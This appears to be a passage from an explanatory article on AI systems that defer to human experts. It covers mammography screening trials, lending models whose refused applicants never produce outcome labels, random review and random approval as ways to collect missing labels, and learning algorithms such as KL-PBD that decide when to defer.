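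Old records suggested a larger reduction in interval cancers than the trial found. In Norwegian records, the version of the AI used in MASAI had given its top score to 45.0% of the cancers that later appeared between screens. If radiologists had found all of those, interval cancers would have fallen by 45%, which is outside the trial's confidence interval. But a high score prevents an interval cancer only if a radiologist agrees and further tests confirm the disease. Kelly and colleagues' system flagged 25% of interval cancers in British records, and a reduction of that size is compatible with the trial's result.

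Neither the simulations nor PRAIM and MASAI measured how accurate radiologists would be if the AI cleared most women and radiologists read only the remaining examinations. The simulations let the AI decide alone but assumed that radiologists would behave as before. Radiologists' behaviour could change in PRAIM and MASAI, but a human still read every examination.

Thresholds chosen on old records can also fail in use. Kelly and colleagues ran their system at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. With thresholds based on data from 2016, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked women by risk about as well as before, but its scores had shifted. The researchers had to reset the thresholds after about two weeks, which lowered the system's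 recall rates to 6.7% and 10%, still above those of the human readers. In a deferral system, a shift like this would change which cases the AI decides and which it leaves to a radiologist.

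## Collecting outcomes while a deferral system is running

In London, the researchers could compare the AI's recalls with the human readers' because people still read every mammogram. Once a deferral system goes live, nobody can make that comparison for the cases the model keeps. Some outcomes go missing too. Suppose a bank lets a model decide the clear loan applications and sends the rest to an officer:

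| Who decides | Decision | Officer's answer on record? | Repayment on record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Approve | No | Yes |
| Model | Refuse | No | No |
| Officer | Approve | Yes | Yes |
| Officer | Refuse | Yes | No |

When the model rejects an application, the bank has only the model's decision, which it can't use to check whether the model was correct.

Which cases lack labels differs between fields. A company that answers customers' questions with a language model may learn the right answer only when it defers a question to an expert. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study the reverse, in which a system sees the right label only if it makes a prediction. They prove that mistakes and needless abstentions can still become a shrinking share of all cases if a fixed and not too complex rule determines every label.

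### How retraining locks in a mistake

Suppose experts are always right and consulting one counts as a quarter of an error. A system should then defer any kind of question that the model gets right less than 75% of the time. On one kind, the model is right 60% of the time but happens to get eight of the first ten deferred questions right. The chance of eight or more is about one in six. The system's estimate of the model's accuracy is then 80%, so it stops deferring these questions and receives no more labels for them. The estimate therefore stays at 80%, and the model makes an average of 40 errors per hundred questions, whereas deferring all hundred would count as 25 errors.

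If early bad luck makes the model look less accurate than it is, the error corrects itself. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time gets only seven of the first ten cases right. The system keeps deferring to experts, and the new labels soon reveal the higher figure. Errors that favor the model therefore last longer than errors that favor the experts. In lending, by contrast, excessive pessimism about some kind of applicant lasts longer than excessive optimism, because a bank sees defaults on the loans it makes but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

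*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) reports this failure in simulations that used language models' answers to real exam questions. One system relied on the model's average accuracy so far at each level of confidence. Across 100 runs on one set of maths problems, it deferred between 15% and 31% of questions. Its excess loss over the best possible rule ranged from the equivalent of 11 errors to 10,658, and tended to be larger in runs that deferred less.

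*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies deterministic rules, which always make the same decision for the same features. It proves that if a bank's first rule is stricter than the best one, and no update approves a kind of applicant that the previous rule refused, retraining never reaches the best rule. Some learning algorithms meet the condition on updates if they make no errors on their training data, because they change only in response to errors. The proof applies narrowly, since most lenders see some unexpected defaults, and many models extrapolate to applicants below the cut-off.

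Extrapolation can fail too. The researchers show this by simulating a bank using real distributions of FICO scores, a common American credit rating. The bank breaks even when 70% of its loans are repaid. It starts by lending to everyone above some score, fits a standard model to the results, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the final decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to nearly the best decisions.

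### Random review and random approval

An operator can collect the missing expert answers and outcomes by randomly selecting a small share of cases, with a probability it sets. It sends an expert some of the cases the model would otherwise decide alone, and it approves some of the loan applicants it would otherwise refuse. Because the selection probability is known, the analyst can weight each selected case by the inverse of that probability and doesn't have to assume ignorability. If 5% of the applicants who would have been refused are given a loan, each of them counts as 20.

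In the example of 1,000 identical-looking applications, the loan officer refused 500. The officer is more accurate than a model that approves everyone if more than 250 of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Suppose that after the officer has recorded each decision, the bank picks 25 of the refused applicants at random and lends to them. If 18 default, the bank estimates that 18 × 20 = 360 of the 500 would have defaulted. The officer's estimated lead is then 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. These 25 loans are just enough to show whether the officer or the model is more accurate, which a million ordinary records could not do. The bank bears the losses on the 18 defaults, less whatever it earns on the other seven loans.

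Random review of the model's cases is safer, but precise estimates need many reviews:

standard error = √( accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases )

With 400 double-reviewed cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error takes 1,600 cases. A hospital whose model keeps 20,000 cases a year would get 400 by reviewing 2% of them. But a deferral rule needs an accuracy estimate for each kind of case, and if the 400 split evenly into ten kinds, each estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points.

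Testing the model and the expert on the same cases measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than testing each on a separate sample, because only the cases where they disagree affect that difference. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the 400 cases, and the expert's accuracy is 4 percentage points higher. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, compared with about 2.8 for two separate samples of 400. The hospital still couldn't be confident that the expert is better.

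All these figures assume that somebody eventually learns the right answers. Without those answers, 400 reviews measure only how often the model and the expert agree. Experts should also receive the reviews in the same form as ordinary deferrals, because the clinicians who knew that an AI had abstained missed more conditions than when they worked alone.

The probability can vary from case to case, as long as the operator records it. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that refusing applicants whom the model expects to repay may seem wasteful, so one of their rules uses chance only below the cut-off:

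chance of approval = 1 if the score is 0 or more, and 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) if it is below 0

An applicant with a score of −1 has a 27% chance of approval and, if approved, has a weight of 3.7. At −3, the chance is 5% and the weight is 21. The bank uses these weights to estimate how profitable other rules would be and improves its rule. It then collects new outcomes and repeats the process.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested the approach on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the outcome. In the simulation, each rule determined who was released and was retrained over 200 rounds using outcomes only for those people. A deterministic rule did slightly better at first. The randomised rules soon overtook it, and after 100 rounds they were also ahead in total, even counting the losses from their early experiments. The researchers acknowledge that the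 records probably already had selective labels, so the test treats a filtered group as the whole population.

### When chance should not decide

An extra review takes an expert's time, but a random approval can hurt people. Kilbertus and colleagues reject complete randomisation partly because it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip. A released defendant might attack someone who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A randomly approved loan can also harm the borrower, because a default damages their credit record.

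Random approval is easiest to justify just below the cut-off, where applicants almost qualified and the expected loss is small. A bank could limit its losses further by offering smaller loans, but people may be more likely to repay a small loan, so the results might not apply to its normal loans.

The law sometimes rules out a lottery. A court can't randomly release defendants who are legally ineligible for release. US mortgage lenders generally have to determine in good faith that a borrower can repay, so they can randomise only among applicants who pass that test. Medicine has similar limits. A hospital can ask radiologists to read a random sample of the mammograms an AI system cleared, but it can't justify biopsies for women with no suspicious findings, so it has to wait for missed cancers to appear. Overlap still fails for any group the operator has to leave out of the lottery, and the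 evaluator has to use bounds or assumptions for that group.

The studies described here contain little evidence from working systems. Kilbertus and colleagues replayed old records, Corbin and colleagues withheld alerts only in simulations, and the Dane County trial randomised only the advice. An operator cannot learn from these studies how carefully experts would review randomly chosen cases, or how the public would react to random approvals.

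### How long to keep experimenting

Kilbertus and colleagues' training objective ignores the losses a bank makes while it learns. Wei includes them, in a simpler problem where all applicants look alike. If c is the success rate at which the bank breaks even, a successful approval earns 1 − c, a failed one loses c, and a refusal earns nothing. Each later decision matters slightly less than the one before it, by a factor γ just below 1. If p is the current estimate of the success rate, the best achievable value is:

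value = the larger of 0 and { p − c + γ × [ p × (value after another success) + (1 − p) × (value after another failure) ] }

The bank should keep approving as long as the expression in braces is positive. This can be true even when p is below c, because the bank may learn from a loan that is expected to lose money that later loans are profitable. Suppose a bank breaks even at 80% repayment, and a new kind of applicant repays at a rate of either 90% or 60%, with equal probability. The average is 75%, so each trial loan has an expected loss of 0.05 units. Twenty trial loans have an expected cost of 1 unit and will usually show which rate is right. The trial is well worth this cost because, if the rate is 90%, the next 1,000 loans earn 100 units.

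Wei proves that the best rule starts lenient and becomes stricter as results accumulate, with a cut-off that rises towards c. The rule is deterministic. Once the bank stops approving applicants, it gets no new results, so its estimate never changes and it never resumes. So even the best rule can permanently shut out good applicants after a run of bad luck, because further testing would cost more than the bank expects to gain.

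The conclusion changes if the bank cares only about its long-run average, which weights later decisions as much as early ones. Any finite number of bad loans then has no effect on the average, and Wei proves that the bank should always keep some chance of approval. Whether to stop experimenting therefore depends on how much the operator values future applicants. Wei's results are mathematical and were not tested on real data, and they assume that the success rate never changes.

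### Experts with a waiting list

In a system that learns by deferring, every new label takes up an expert's time and can delay other cases. Saketos and colleagues model a language model that answers questions and reports a level of confidence, and a pool of experts with a queue. The label for a deferred question arrives only when an expert has dealt with it. If the accuracy at each confidence level were known, the best rule would be to defer when:

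(1 − model's accuracy at this confidence level) × cost of an error > cost of the review + expected cost of the extra waiting

As the queue grows, the right-hand side grows too, so the system should accept less reliable answers.

KL-PBD has to learn the accuracies, so it applies this rule using a cautious estimate for each confidence level, the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the labels so far. In the earlier example, a system stopped deferring after eight right answers out of ten. If KL-PBD is set up for 100,000 questions in total, its estimate after those ten answers is only about 10%, so it keeps deferring. After 800 right answers out of 1,000, the estimate is about 73%.

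Regret is the expected extra loss compared with a rule that knows the accuracies from the start. With K confidence levels and T questions, KL-PBD's regret grows at most in proportion to K log T if every accuracy is clearly above or below the relevant cut-offs. In the worst case, it grows roughly in proportion to √(KT). Ten times as many questions then lead to about three times as much regret, so the extra loss per question shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

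They tested KL-PBD on three public sets of questions, with 100,000 questions drawn at random in each run. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. A review cost a quarter of an error. The table shows average regret, measured in errors, for the larger of two models in the main tests:

| Rule | School maths | Competition maths | Medical exams |
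|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Less cautious version of KL-PBD | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Uses average accuracy so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Takes the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Cautious, but ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On the medical questions, using average accuracy led to about 2.2 extra errors per hundred questions, compared with 0.1 for KL-PBD. The model's confidence was a poor guide there, since the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Confidence was more informative on competition maths, where relying on it without any learning did better than the original KL-PBD.

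Answer keys stood in for human experts, in line with the method's assumption that experts are always right. Because of that assumption, the method can't detect when an expert is worse than the model. The guarantee also assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. If accuracy dropped at a level that KL-PBD had stopped deferring, as could happen after a shift like the one in London, there would be no new labels to reveal the problem. Reviewing a small random share of the model's cases would catch it, but the reviews would have to continue for as long as the system runs.

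### When applicants respond to the rule

Publishing a lending rule can change the applicants, for example by leading people to improve their credit scores. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a bank that publishes a rule, observes the new applicants, learns which approved applicants repay, and retrains. Earlier research showed that if the bank saw every outcome and applicants' responses were mild enough, retraining would settle on a stable rule, one that best fits the population it produces.

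Retraining only on approved applicants can end up far from that rule, even if nobody responds to it. In the researchers' example, one group makes up 90% of applicants and another 10%, and everyone would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, so raising one group's score lowers the other's. Trained on all applicants' outcomes, it would score both groups equally and approve everyone. If it starts by approving only the small group, its new training data contains only repayments from that group, and retraining pushes that group's score as high as possible and the large group's as low as possible.

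Their remedy is to train against a near-worst case for the refused applicants, using a range for each one's chance of repayment. The range is based on similar applicants the bank has approved at some point, and on a limit L on how fast the chance of repayment can change with an applicant's features. If L is 0.15 and an approved applicant one unit away has a 60% chance, the refused applicant's chance is between 45% and 75%. The researchers prove that the resulting rules stay within a bounded distance of the stable one, but not that the rules converge. The bound is smaller when the ranges are narrower or the bank refuses fewer people.

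In a simulation with 100,000 applicants and 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closest to the stable rule and had almost the same prediction loss as retraining with every label. Adding approved applicants from earlier rounds did little to improve ordinary retraining. When applicants responded more strongly, an older method matched the new method's loss by filling in the missing labels with the model's own predictions, but its rules were further from the stable one. The starting scores and repayment rates came from real FICO data, but the researchers chose the formula for how applicants respond.

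The method still depends on L, which the bank can't estimate from approved applicants alone if it always refuses everyone below a cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore also simulated random approvals to estimate L, aiming to err on the high side. The estimate averaged 0.457 with 200 random approvals, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000, compared with the 0.15 they had used before. Using 0.287 increased the final rule's distance from the stable one from 0.212 to 0.363 but raised its prediction loss by only 0.001.
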